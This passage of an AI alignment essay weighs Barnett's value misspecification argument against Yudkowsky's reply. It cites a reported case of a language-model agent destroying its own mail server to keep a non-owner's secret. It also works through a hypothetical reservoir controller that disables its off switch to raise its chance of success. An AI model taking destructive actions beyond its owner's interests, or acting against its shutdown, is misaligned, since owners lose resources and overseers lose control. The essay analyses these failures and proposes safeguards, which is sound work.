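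*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that language models had made the problem look easier than MIRI expected. Barnett separated the task of producing a function people can use to judge how good or bad an outcome is from the task of getting an AI to pursue the outcomes it rates highly. He thought MIRI's researchers had described both as hard. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and get an answer about as good as an average person's.

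Yudkowsky replied in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. He wrote that he had never argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. The essay was about the complexity of what people would have to get it to want. A machine might know that the owner wanted his mother alive and still maximise her distance from the building, because that was its goal.

The reply is correct about understanding, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had already separated understanding values from having them. He argued that people can now consult a model's judgements, which is progress on writing the goal. If human-level judgement is good enough, a large part of the problem has become much easier. Whether it is good enough depends on how the machine uses it. A person who asks about two plans for a reservoir will probably get sensible answers. A planner that searches millions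 of plans would exploit the model's mistakes, as it would errors in a world model.

Using a language model this way would also make a symbolic AGI much less legible. Its goal might be a single line, "maximise the model's rating of the outcome", but the content of that goal would be inside a neural network. People could ask the network questions, but they couldn't read that content or prove much about it.

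Later evidence on whether language models do what people mean is mixed. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like the one in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a language-model agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner, when it could have asked that person to change a password. The paper attributes this to a lack of common sense, since the agent did not take into account that its owner would also lose the use of the server. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model can answer questions about consequences well and still overlook them when it acts.

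### Systems that don't maximise

Most of these dangers come from maximising, which a symbolic system doesn't have to do. The three-rule pump controller applies its rules without comparing futures in which it is switched off or left on, so its rules don't lead it to protect its off switch. Designers can also add constraints. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents whose developers give them norms that prevent them from running a red light or lying.

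Designers could also limit the goal. In a talk that Barnett quotes, Soares recommended starting with goals of limited scope instead of trying to solve all of morality. For example, the reservoir controller might accept the first plan it finds that generates at least 95 units of electricity and leaves enough water for the farms. These requirements would allow sharing the water but rule out diverting it. Electricity beyond 95 units would be worth nothing, so the controller would have no reason to look for extreme plans.

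The off switch shows that a limited target isn't enough. If the controller maximises its *chance* of reaching 95 units, it disables the switch, because doing so raises that chance from 0.9 to 1 and still leaves 99 units. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 0.85 chance, it can either disable the switch or leave it alone, and its choice may depend on which plan it considers first.

A rule against touching the switch would solve the problem. Soares and colleagues were right to distrust such rules for an agent with a strong reason to get around them, but this controller has almost no reason to. The limited goal and the rule therefore work better together than either does alone.

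Omohundro's argument about consistency doesn't exclude a system that aims for enough of something rather than as much as possible. A utility function that gives 1 to every day with enough electricity and water, and 0 to every other day, contains no circular preferences. But people would find it much harder to decide what counts as enough for a general intelligence than for a reservoir. If they asked it to find a cure for a disease, even a modest chance of success might require plans as far-reaching as a maximiser's.
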